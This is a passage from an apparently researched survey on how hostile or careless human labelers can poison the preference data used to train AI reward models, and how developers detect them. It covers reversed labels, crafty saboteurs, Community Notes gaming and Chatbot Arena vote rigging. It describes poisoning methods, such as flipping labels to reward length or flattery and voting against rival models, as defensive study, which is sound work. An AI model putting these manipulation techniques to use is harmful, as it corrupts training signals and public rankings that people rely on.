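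A simple version of partial pooling, for a labeler who is usually right 90% of the time, adds ten imaginary labels to each topic, nine right and one wrong. An honest labeler who happens to get seven out of ten right on a topic then scores (7 + 9)/20 = 0.80 instead of 0.70. The hostile labeler who gets one out of ten right scores 0.50, so their vote on that topic no longer counts. But if they have given only three labels on the topic, all false, they score 9/13, or 0.69, and their false answers still count as evidence. Partial pooling assumes that a labeler's accuracy is similar across topics, which isn't true of a selective saboteur.

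Separate models of each labeler, as in Dawson and Polikar's three stages, might work better against labelers who are hostile on only one topic. Each model takes an item's content as input, so it can learn that its labeler reverses labels on that topic. If ten examples are too few to learn this from, the model can't reproduce the sabotage either, and will probably vote on that topic much as it does on others. Models of labelers who never saw the topic also vote on it, which dilutes the hostile votes if those labelers' judgment on other topics applies there too. Nobody seems to have tested this, as Dawson and Polikar's hostile labelers followed the same rule on every item.

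### Right on easy items, wrong on harder ones

A hostile labeler can also choose which items to mislabel by their difficulty. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (Kurve, Miller and Kesidis, 2013) gives each labeler a skill and a separate intention, honest or hostile. The chance that a labeler can solve an item depends on the gap between their skill and the item's difficulty, and all labelers guess on items beyond their skill. A simple hostile labeler gives a wrong answer to every item they can solve, while a "crafty" one answers the easy items correctly and lies only on the harder ones.

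The next table shows a simplified case with four possible answers, so a guess is right 25% of the time. Half the items are easy, 30% are of medium difficulty and 20% are too hard for everyone.

| Labeler | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, skilled | 100% | 100% | 25% | 85% |
| Honest, less skilled | 100% | 25% | 25% | 62.5% |
| Hostile, simple | 0% | 0% | 25% | 5% |
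| Hostile, crafty | 100% | 0% | 25% | 55% |

The crafty labeler's overall accuracy is close to an honest beginner's, but medium items can tell the two apart, because the crafty labeler always gets them wrong and a beginner sometimes gets them right by luck. A beginner has a 6% chance of getting ten medium items all wrong and a 0.3% chance of getting twenty all wrong. Check items should therefore include some that are hard enough for a crafty labeler to lie about. Developers tend to prefer easy ones because nobody disputes the answers. Kurve and colleagues describe the crafty type but ran experiments only on the simple one.

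### Labelers who turn hostile later

A labeler can earn a good score and then exploit it by giving false labels. Kurve and colleagues note that a reputation reflects performance on past tasks, which may not predict performance on new ones. If a labeler gives 1,000 labels at 90% accuracy and then reverses every judgment, their average since joining stays above 50% for another 1,000 labels. A running average that gives each new label a weight of 2% falls below 50% after about 35. Because it responds faster, it also fluctuates by about three percentage points for an honest labeler.

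The cumulative sum test, which factories have long used to notice when a machine goes out of adjustment, suits this problem. In a simple form, a counter starts at zero, goes up by one for each check item the labeler gets wrong, and goes down by one for each they get right, but never below zero. The developer investigates when the counter reaches five.

| Accuracy on check items | Average number of check items before the alarm |
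|---|---|
| 90% | 83,000 |
| 75% | 716 |
| 50% | 30 |
| 10% | 6 |

An honest labeler almost never sets off the alarm. A labeler who starts reversing every label sets it off after about six check items, which takes about 120 labels if one item in twenty is a check item. The developer should then set aside every label that person has given since the counter was last at zero, including those given before the alarm.

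A labeler who slips from 90% to 75% accuracy can continue for more than 14,000 labels on average before the alarm goes off. An attacker who adds a few false labels at a time will therefore probably escape detection, as will one who targets a single topic that rarely comes up among the check items. The developer can limit the damage by capping the weight given to labelers with good records, so that someone with years of honest work doesn't have a decisive vote during a brief attack. The alarm doesn't reveal a motive, since it also goes off if a tired person stops reading or a new owner takes over the account.

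### When a dissenter looks like a saboteur

Everything above assumes that the developer can say which label is right. A model with one shared truth cannot represent honest differences in what people want. *Beyond Consensus* describes the whole family of methods that began with Dawid and Skene as assuming that each item has one hidden label and treating disagreement as a sign of unreliable labelers.

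Suppose eighty labelers prefer short answers and twenty prefer detailed ones. A reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons scores short answers 1.4 points higher, which matches an 80% chance of preferring them. TriTrust-PBRL would probably give the twenty a score of −1 and reverse their labels. The reward model then learns from labels that all favour short answers, so each person who asks for more detail pushes the chatbot towards brevity. It's worse if the twenty disagree with the others on only 60% of comparisons, because a single negative score also reverses their labels on the 40% where they agree.

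Hosseini and colleagues write that diverse preferences are not usually a concern in robotics, where the goal is fairly standard, but arise naturally with language models. They cite research in which labelers had legitimate reasons to disagree on more than 30% of preference examples. Their results with simulated robots therefore support reversing a labeler's choices when everybody should want the same thing, but not for chatbot answers in general.

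In *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024), the same calculation is used to detect dissent as to detect sabotage. The method records each choice as +1 or −1, measures how each pair of labelers' choices vary together, and uses these figures to compute one weight per labeler. The sign of the weighted sum of the choices gives the crowd's label. Earlier work had proved that the weights can expose a "cartel", a small group trying to steer the result away from the truth. *Crowd-PrefRL* redefines a cartel as a minority that consistently differs from the majority, for instance because it has other goals, and uses the same weights to find it. Whether a detected group counts as dissenting or hostile therefore depends on the developer's interpretation. The method also assumes that at least 51% of the crowd share one goal.

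Repeating items can separate some of these people, because a labeler who contradicts themselves is probably not expressing a firm view of any kind.

| Labeler | Repeats their own answers | Agrees with the majority on taste | Passes factual check items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | No | About half the time | No |
| Hostile, reverses everything | Yes | No | No |
| Honest dissenter | Yes | No | Yes |
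| Partisan who misreports their taste | Yes | No | Yes |

The last two rows are the same. A developer can identify careless labelers and crude saboteurs from their labels. To distinguish a sincere minority from people pretending to be one, the developer needs other evidence, such as signs that one person controls the accounts.

### What happens when a developer removes inconsistent labelers

A study of harm ratings shows how much a well-meant filter can change. The ratings come from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100. Most of the prompts were deliberately borderline, such as a question about how a security researcher would take an app apart.

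Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, grouped those people by consistency. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy and child harm, and the researchers kept only the themes on which all three agreed. For each person and theme with at least five prompts, they divided the variance of the person's ratings within the theme by the variance of a random selection of the same person's ratings. They classed people above the median ratio as inconsistent. They then repeatedly drew five people for each prompt and took a majority verdict on whether it was harmful, using a cutoff of 50.

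They report that removing the inconsistent people reversed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but that figure seems to combine two results from their appendix. Compared with a vote drawn from everyone, 17 of the 150 verdicts changed when only consistent people voted, and 11 changed when only inconsistent people did. Together that makes 28, or nearly 19%. Removing the inconsistent people changed only 17 verdicts, or 11%.

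Even 11% is a lot, and the changes lean toward harmful ratings. The consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so the filter makes the labels stricter as well as more consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a reason not to treat everyone's ratings as interchangeable, since an ordinary vote counts unstable and permissive judgments as much as stable ones.

But this measure may penalise careful people. A labeler who rates every prompt about children at 90 and every prompt about privacy at 30 counts as perfectly consistent, because their ratings don't vary within a theme. Another labeler might rate mild prompts at 30 and severe ones at 90, whatever the theme. Their ratings vary as much within a theme as across all prompts, so they score the same as someone with no stable view. PluriHarms deliberately mixes mild and severe prompts, so the filter may remove people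 for noticing the difference. This could also explain why the "consistent" half is stricter, if it includes people who condemn whole themes.

Age, income, politics and other personal traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so the filter doesn't obviously exclude one social group. But the study included no known hostile labelers, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

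Exact repeats test a labeler's consistency more fairly than variation within a theme does. In PRISM, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each labeler's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. They estimate that a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 labeling budget.

### What the labels are for

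Whether a developer may discard a dissenting label depends on why they asked for it. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that researchers should treat disagreement according to how subjective the labeling task is. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* is more precise and describes three roles labelers can play. In the extension role, they apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. In the evidence role, they help establish a fact about the world or about what a community believes. In the authority role, they help decide how the system should behave because they represent the public, much like a small legislature.

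In the table below, the examples come from the paper, and the last column applies its distinctions to the defence.

| Role of the labelers | Example | What the defence may discard |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral | Anything the designers disagree with |
| Evidence about the world | Whether a medicine dose is correct | Labels from people who do badly on check items |
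| Evidence about a community's views | Whether a word in a song is offensive | Careless answers, extra accounts, people outside the community |
| Authority | Whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy | Extra accounts, people whom the selection procedure did not choose |

Real projects differ in whether they screen labelers for agreement. OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning their InstructGPT models with their own preferences, and they screened labelers by agreement with their own labels, using 75% as a soft threshold. Anthropic's researchers let labelers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement, though they banned a few whose work was very poor. Each policy suits its project's purpose, but OpenAI's screening would defeat a project meant to learn community standards, because it removes the people who could show that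 the designers' views differ from the community's. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* also warns against using agreement between labelers as a quality check in such a project, since labelers should disagree where the public does.

Reversing a labeler's choices is safest for questions of fact, where a person who is reliably wrong provides evidence of what is right. If labelers speak for a community or for themselves, reversal records a preference that nobody expressed.

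It also becomes less clear what counts as a false label. On a question of taste, a label is false only if it misstates the labeler's own view, which the developer can't observe. If labelers have the authority to decide, even a spiteful label may have to count, as a spiteful vote does in an election. The paper allows some limits, such as requiring judgments about harm to rest on a reasonable idea of what harm is. But a developer who uses such a limit to exclude people should state it before collecting the labels, or it could become a way of removing opponents.

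The paper's main recommendation is to divide labeling into separate questions, each with its own procedure. For the defence, this means giving each labeler a separate score for each kind of question. A labeler who fails the dosage questions should lose influence over medical facts, but that failure is no reason to ignore their view of a political controversy.

### Whether keeping identities helps minorities

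Defenders of labeler tracking can reply that pooling labels is worse for minorities. If 30% of pooled labels favour detailed answers, every labeler may want detail 30% of the time, or 30% of labelers may always want it. Without identifiers, a developer can't tell which is true, and so can't know whether there is a minority to accommodate.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) introduce *NUTMEG*, a method that gives each item a separate true label for each group of labelers and scores each labeler on how often they follow their own group's view instead of answering carelessly. They tested it on 150 simulated labelers, a fifth of them in a minority, with five labels on each of 500 items. As the two groups disagreed on more items, methods that assume one true label per item lost more of the minority's view, while NUTMEG recovered most of it. Its scores also correlated more strongly with how careful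 the labelers actually were (0.81, against 0.58 for a similar method that assumes one true label). On real data, NUTMEG improved predictions of what different groups find polite but made no significant difference for what they find offensive.

Reaching 92% accuracy took five labels per item for a group making up 30% of the crowd, and more than fifteen for a group making up 10%. The main reason is probably that many items get no label from anyone in the smaller group. With five randomly chosen labelers per item, 17% of items get no label from a 30% group, and 59% get none from a 10% group. With fifteen labelers, 21% still get none from the 10% group.

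Dividing labelers into groups also means that hostile labelers need fewer people to form a majority. NUTMEG needs to know each labeler's group, and labelers usually report their own background. In a group of fifteen, eight people who lied about their background could decide which view is attributed to the group, although they are only 5% of all labelers. Ivey and colleagues did not test this, since the careless labelers in their simulations answered at random.

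A minority's influence over a shared model depends on how the labelers' preferences are combined, so finding the minority is not enough alone to give it influence. In a hypothetical example, 70 labelers prefer a brief answer, 30 prefer a detailed one, and a third answer is a compromise.

| Answer | Score from the 70 | Score from the 30, if sincere | Score from the 30, if hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
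| Brief | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Detailed | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Compromise | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 |

In the last column, the thirty are hostile labelers rather than a real minority. They want the detailed answer to win because it does harm, and they exaggerate as much as the scale allows. The table below shows which answer each of four rules selects.

| Combining rule | Winner if the 30 are sincere | Winner if the 30 are hostile |
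|---|---|---|
| Average | Compromise | Brief |
| Median | Brief | Brief |
| Scores that reverse the 30 | Brief | Brief |
| Best result for the worse-off group | Compromise | Detailed |

Taking the median resists the attack by ignoring the thirty hostile labelers, and reversing their scores resists it by opposing them. Both rules treat a sincere minority the same way, so tracking identities with either one doesn't help that minority, and reversal leaves it worse off than pooling would. The rule that favours the worse-off group protects a sincere minority best, but it also lets a hostile minority impose an answer that the other seventy labelers score at 0.1.

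The average does reasonably well in both cases, but only because every score must lie between 0 and 1. The thirty could still make the compromise win by giving it a 1 and the other answers a 0, which would leave the seventy with an answer they score 0.3 below their favourite. They could never impose an answer that the seventy score more than 0.43 below their favourite, since 0.43 is the ratio of 30 to 70. A developer who wants to listen to minorities has to accept a loss of about that size from a hostile group as large as the minority.

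Where people don't need the same answer, the developer can avoid much of this conflict by giving each person or group its own model. A group that lies about its taste in writing style then mostly spoils its own chatbot. Li and colleagues found that adapting safety models to individuals improved predictions of how those individuals rate harm, though plenty of error remained. Separate models would be dangerous for requests that threaten other people, because a group that rates instructions for a weapon as harmless would get a model that supplies them.

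## Testing the defence and using it on feedback from the public

The limits so far on how much hostile labelers can change the result come from small invented crowds, or from theorems whose constants are often too large to be useful. So a developer with a real workforce and a large neural network has to measure that change directly.

### Removing labelers and adding hostile ones

The most direct test is to remove one labeler's labels, train the reward model again, and compare the two versions on a fixed set of answer pairs. Only differences between scores matter, so the developer should record how much the score gap in each pair changes and how often the preferred answer changes. Two training runs on identical labels also differ a little. If those runs disagree on the preferred answer in 1.5% of the pairs, and removing a labeler changes it in 2%, that labeler has had hardly any measurable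 effect.

The developer should also test the chatbot, because a small shift in the reward can cause a large change in behaviour, as with the politeness weight. Training a new chatbot for each test takes a lot of compute, so the developer can instead draw, say, sixteen answers to each prompt from the existing chatbot and see which one each reward model ranks first.

Removing a labeler measures only the damage that person has already done, which may be less than they could do. It also misses damage done by groups. If ten accounts gave the same false labels, removing one leaves nine, and the result barely changes. The developer therefore also needs to add simulated hostile labelers, first increasing their number and then the number of labels each one gives, and plot how the result changes.

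The table shows results from such a test in an invented project. A hundred honest labelers give 200 labels each and choose the longer answer half the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.06 between labelers. The hostile accounts always choose the longer answer. Each figure is the bonus, in points, that the reward model gives to longer answers.

| Hostile accounts | Labels from each | Pooled labels | Pooled, at most 200 per account | Median of the labelers' rates |
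|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.02 | 0.02 | under 0.01 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 1.10 | 0.02 | under 0.01 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| 90 | 200 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.40 |
| 110 | 200 | 1.16 | 1.16 | no limit |

Capping the number of labels per account stops a single account from flooding the data, but it doesn't help when the hostile labels come from many accounts. Taking the median across accounts works much better until hostile accounts become the majority. It then does worse than pooling all the labels, because the honest labels in a pool still dilute the hostile ones.

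The developer should also run the same comparison with no hostile labelers, to find out what harm the defence does. In the invented project it does none, because the honest labelers' tastes are symmetric. If thirty of them instead chose the longer answer nine times in ten, pooling would give longer answers a bonus of 0.49 points, while the median would give them only 0.14.

Always choosing the longer answer is a crude attack, so the developer should repeat the test with accounts that lie about one topic and with accounts that stay just inside the honest range. The largest change the developer finds is only a lower bound on what a cleverer attacker could achieve.

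### Influence functions as a substitute for retraining

Retraining without each labeler in turn is too expensive in a large project. An influence function estimates the effect of a removal without retraining. It asks how the finished model would shift if one label counted very slightly less, and then extends that shift in a straight line to the label's complete removal. For any quantity f that depends on the model, the predicted change from removing label i is

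∇f · H⁻¹ g_i.

Here g_i is the direction in which label i's error pulls the model's parameters, H measures how firmly the labels together hold the parameters in place, and ∇f converts a shift in the parameters into a change in f. When f is a prediction or the error on a test set, these values can be added across labels. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) used this property in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* to estimate a person's total influence by adding up the influences of everything that person contributed.

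The invented project has only one parameter, the bonus for longer answers, so the calculation is easy to check. Including the flooder's 20,000, the pool has 40,000 labels, three quarters of them for the longer answer. H is then 40,000 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 7,500. Each of the flooder's labels has a g of −0.25, so removing one should change the bonus by −0.25/7,500. Over 20,000 labels that comes to −0.67, but retraining without the flooder changes the bonus by −1.10. The estimate is too small because H includes the flooder's labels, which retraining leaves out. For the hostile account with only 200 labels, the estimate and the true change are both −0.02.

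Koh and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They trained simple classifiers on five datasets and removed 1,700 groups of items from each, with each group making up between 0.25% and 25% of the data. The estimated ranking of the groups' effects closely matched the actual ranking (rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99), but the estimates usually understated the size of the effect. They also estimated the influence of each person who had written examples for MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.86. Removing the 35,000 examples written by the most prolific person made the model worse, as estimated. In general, though, the number of examples a person wrote did not predict their influence.

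Influence estimates work well for choosing which labelers to remove in a retraining test, but they are weak evidence that the damage is small. Koh and colleagues constructed cases in which the estimate had the wrong sign, and their theory covers only models much simpler than a neural network.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied the method to reward models with eight billion parameters. They took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and reversed either 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers or 4.2% to favour flattering ones. They then estimated how each label affected the reward model's error on a small trusted set, in which the better answer was concise or free of flattery, and flagged the labels that increased the error most.

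The influence estimates ranked a randomly chosen reversed label as more harmful than a randomly chosen untouched one 80% of the time for length and 71% of the time for flattery. Guessing would give 50%, and methods based on distance or on the model's own uncertainty reached about 60%. On the original data, with no added errors, people judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. The method is also fast enough for large projects. Compressing the data for 100,000 comparisons took about eleven hours, and the influence estimates then took a minute and a half.

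These scores are for single labels, and Min, Lee and colleagues did not add them up by labeler. Doing so should help a great deal. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, 80% means that false labels score on average about 1.2 standard deviations higher than true ones. That gap is too small to show that any one label is false. But a labeler who lies on 40 of 200 labels would average 0.24 standard deviations above an honest one, and chance alone moves such an average by only about 0.07.

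The defence's weak point is the trusted set. Fifty comparisons were enough, but they had to resemble the training data and match the fault being looked for. With a trusted set from a different dataset, the 80% result fell to 62%. Developers also won't have a trusted set that reveals a kind of sabotage they haven't thought of.

### Judging users by whether they notice a weaker model

Paid labelers often give hundreds of labels each, on items the developer chooses. Members of the public usually give only a few, choose their own prompts, and can easily open new accounts. For example, OpenAI sometimes shows a ChatGPT user two answers and asks which is better. It can't add check items to such a conversation or ask several people to judge the same private question.

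In 2022, Ju and colleagues had already scored the users of a public chatbot to filter out trolls. They found that judging users by their whole record worked better than judging each message separately.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest producing the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. A user who reads carefully should prefer the stronger model's answer more often. If careful people prefer it at rate μ, the chance that user j does so is

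1/2 + η_j (μ − 1/2).

The score η_j measures how carefully user j chooses, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone fully attentive. When μ is 0.98, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model about 49 times out of 50, and a random clicker picks it about 25 times. When μ is 0.74, the attentive user picks it about 37 times, which is still distinguishable from 25. With only five comparisons at the same μ, the expected counts are 3.7 and 2.5, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

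Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. They kept the 80% who seemed most careful and trained a language model on those users' choices. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat those of the original model.

| Stronger model's win rate (μ) | Trained on all users | Trained on the most careful 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% |
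| 50% | 59% | 59% |

The improvement requires the developer to deliberately show users some worse answers. The method also needs a reliable value of μ, because a fully attentive user with μ at 0.6 behaves exactly like a careless user with μ at 1. Cai and Li propose estimating μ from a few dozen comparisons that experts have judged. They assume that μ is the same for everyone, so a user who asks only simple questions that both models answer well will look careless.

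None of the simulated users was hostile. Because the score can't fall below zero, a user who reverses every choice gets the same score as one who clicks at random, which is acceptable if the developer only wants to discard such users. A selective saboteur is more dangerous, because the method measures attention and a saboteur may be paying close attention. Someone who answers 48 comparisons carefully and reverses the two that matter to them would still score about 0.92 when μ is 0.98.

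### Community Notes

The social network X has a system called Community Notes, which lets users write notes that add context to misleading posts and rate whether other users' notes are helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. By November 2026, the system was every hour fitting about nine million numbers to the ratings of roughly 1.5 million users, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026).

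The system estimates two numbers for each user and two for each note. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula, in which the predicted rating of note n by user u is

m + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n,

where 1 means helpful, 0 means not helpful, and m is the average rating. The number i_u measures how generous the user is, and f_u is the user's position on a single scale of viewpoints. The note has a position f_n too, and its i_n measures the support that viewpoint doesn't explain. X normally requires i_n to exceed 0.40.

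Suppose 900 users have positions of +0.5 and 100 have positions of −0.5, all are equally generous, and the average rating is 0.5. If the large group calls a note helpful and the small group doesn't, the formula fits perfectly with f_n = 1 and i_n = 0, so the note stays hidden despite its 90% support. If both groups call it helpful, f_n is 0 and i_n is 0.5, and X shows the note. This example ignores the real system's penalty on large values. A hostile majority with one viewpoint therefore can't publish whatever it likes, though it could under an ordinary vote.

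But users choose which notes to rate, and their ratings determine their positions. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes, simulated 100 hostile accounts on X's published data. Each account first rated 100 existing notes so as to reach a chosen position. The accounts reached positions from about −0.4 to +0.4, covering most of the range of real users. Such accounts can then all support the same note, and the formula will count this as agreement between people with different views. Among notes that had at least ten ratings and below-median scores, up to 10.7% needed fewer than ten extra ratings to pass the threshold.

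Selvam and colleagues also found that rating a note "not helpful" can sometimes raise its score. A simplified version of the fit, without penalties, shows why. It plots ratings against users' positions and draws the best straight line, and the note's score depends on the line's height at position zero. If users at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 all give a 1, the line is flat and its height at zero is 1. Adding a 0 from a user at 0.4 tilts the line and raises its height at zero to 1.5. A hostile user can therefore help a note by appearing to oppose it, and a filter that checks only for suspicious support would miss this.

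These simulations cover only the central formula. X also searches for groups of accounts that rate together and has added defences against this particular attack. The results show what the formula allows, but not how often anyone has tried the attack on the live service. X publishes its code and, after 48 hours, its ratings, which lets outsiders test the system but also helps attackers calculate where their accounts stand.

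*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) describes a rule that offers some protection against new accounts by counting a user's ratings only after the user has given at least ten. However, a determined attacker can easily give ten ratings, and a script could give even the 100 in the simulation.

A user's position also doesn't measure honesty, because a sincere partisan and a hostile account that imitates one get the same f_u. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X keeps positions to a single number to avoid overfitting, so the system can't tell apart people who agree on that scale but differ in other ways. The model also fits all the numbers jointly, so containment fails, as it does in any method with shared parts.

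### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A Bradley-Terry fit turns the votes into a public ranking. Unlike Tournesol's ranking, the one described in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) has no separate estimate for each voter. The site instead tests whether the votes from each internet address look unusual.

For each vote, the test calculates p, the share of earlier votes on the same two models that were at least as favourable to a particular one of them. A surprising vote has a small p. After j votes, the test adds up

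M = −2 (log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_j)

and flags the voter if M is above a threshold at any of five randomly timed checks. If only 20% of earlier voters made a certain choice, each such vote adds 3.2. Twenty in a row make 64, just above the threshold of about 60. A voter who does this only half the time stays well below it. As the formula stands, it also notices surprises in only one direction for each pair, because the least favourable vote always has a p of 1 and adds nothing.

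The site's developers tried the test on 25 ordinary users and 25 anomalous ones, whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless. At one setting, it flagged 13 of the anomalous users and one ordinary user, missing nearly half of the anomalous group. The anomalous users were also easy cases whom the developers had found by reading their prompts, not people trying to rig the ranking. *SciArena* (2025), a similar site for scientific questions, adopted the same test.

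Rigging the ranking requires knowing which model wrote which answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), written in cooperation with the site, found that an attacker could use simple word counts to identify a chosen model's answers more than 95% of the time. In simulations on 1.7 million real votes, lifting the fifth-placed model to first took about 3,100 hostile votes. Because the site picks models at random, the attacker would need some 206,000 conversations to cast that many.

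*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the attack is more efficient when the attacker votes in every conversation. An attacker can help a model even when it isn't taking part, by voting against the rival just ahead of it. With 20,000 hostile votes, this raised models by about ten places, compared with about four when the attacker voted only if the favoured model appeared. Hiding the favoured model from a suspected voter doesn't stop the attack, because the model still rose by five or six places when the site never showed it to the attacker.

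Testing individual voters helped only against careless attackers. In simulations by Min, Pang and colleagues, when attackers cast about 20% of their votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. Discarding votes that contradicted the existing ranking reduced the damage, but attackers could still raise a model by six or seven places. Such a filter also discards honest votes showing that a model deserves a different rank.

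A few votes can change a ranking even without an attack. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, used influence functions to find the votes that mattered most, removed them and refitted the ranking. Removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. In both votes, a leading model had lost to one ranked below fortieth. This is a worst case, since the researchers chose the two votes after seeing all the data, and the two leading models had almost equal scores. A developer who tests a reward model should therefore record changes in scores as well as changes in order, to avoid mistaking a harmless swap between near-ties for a serious failure.

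There is little evidence from the live Chatbot Arena site. In January 2025 its operators knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking, though their own test could easily have missed a careful one. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) reports that 100 automated queries sent to the site in October 2024 got past both of its checks for bots. At the time, the site was adding logins and further checks, so this result may no longer hold.

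Since no test catches every hostile voter, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* measures defences by how much they raise the cost of an attack. The total cost is the number of accounts times the price per account, plus the number of actions times the price per action, plus the cost of learning to recognise the model. Without defences, only the last cost is significant, at about $440. If the site limited each account to 100 conversations a day, an attacker who needed 206,000 conversations within thirty days would need 69 accounts. A developer who trains on feedback from the public can use the same calculation. The test with simulated labelers gives the number of accounts needed to shift the chatbot by an unacceptable amount, and the developer can compare the price of those accounts with what the shift would be worth to an attacker.
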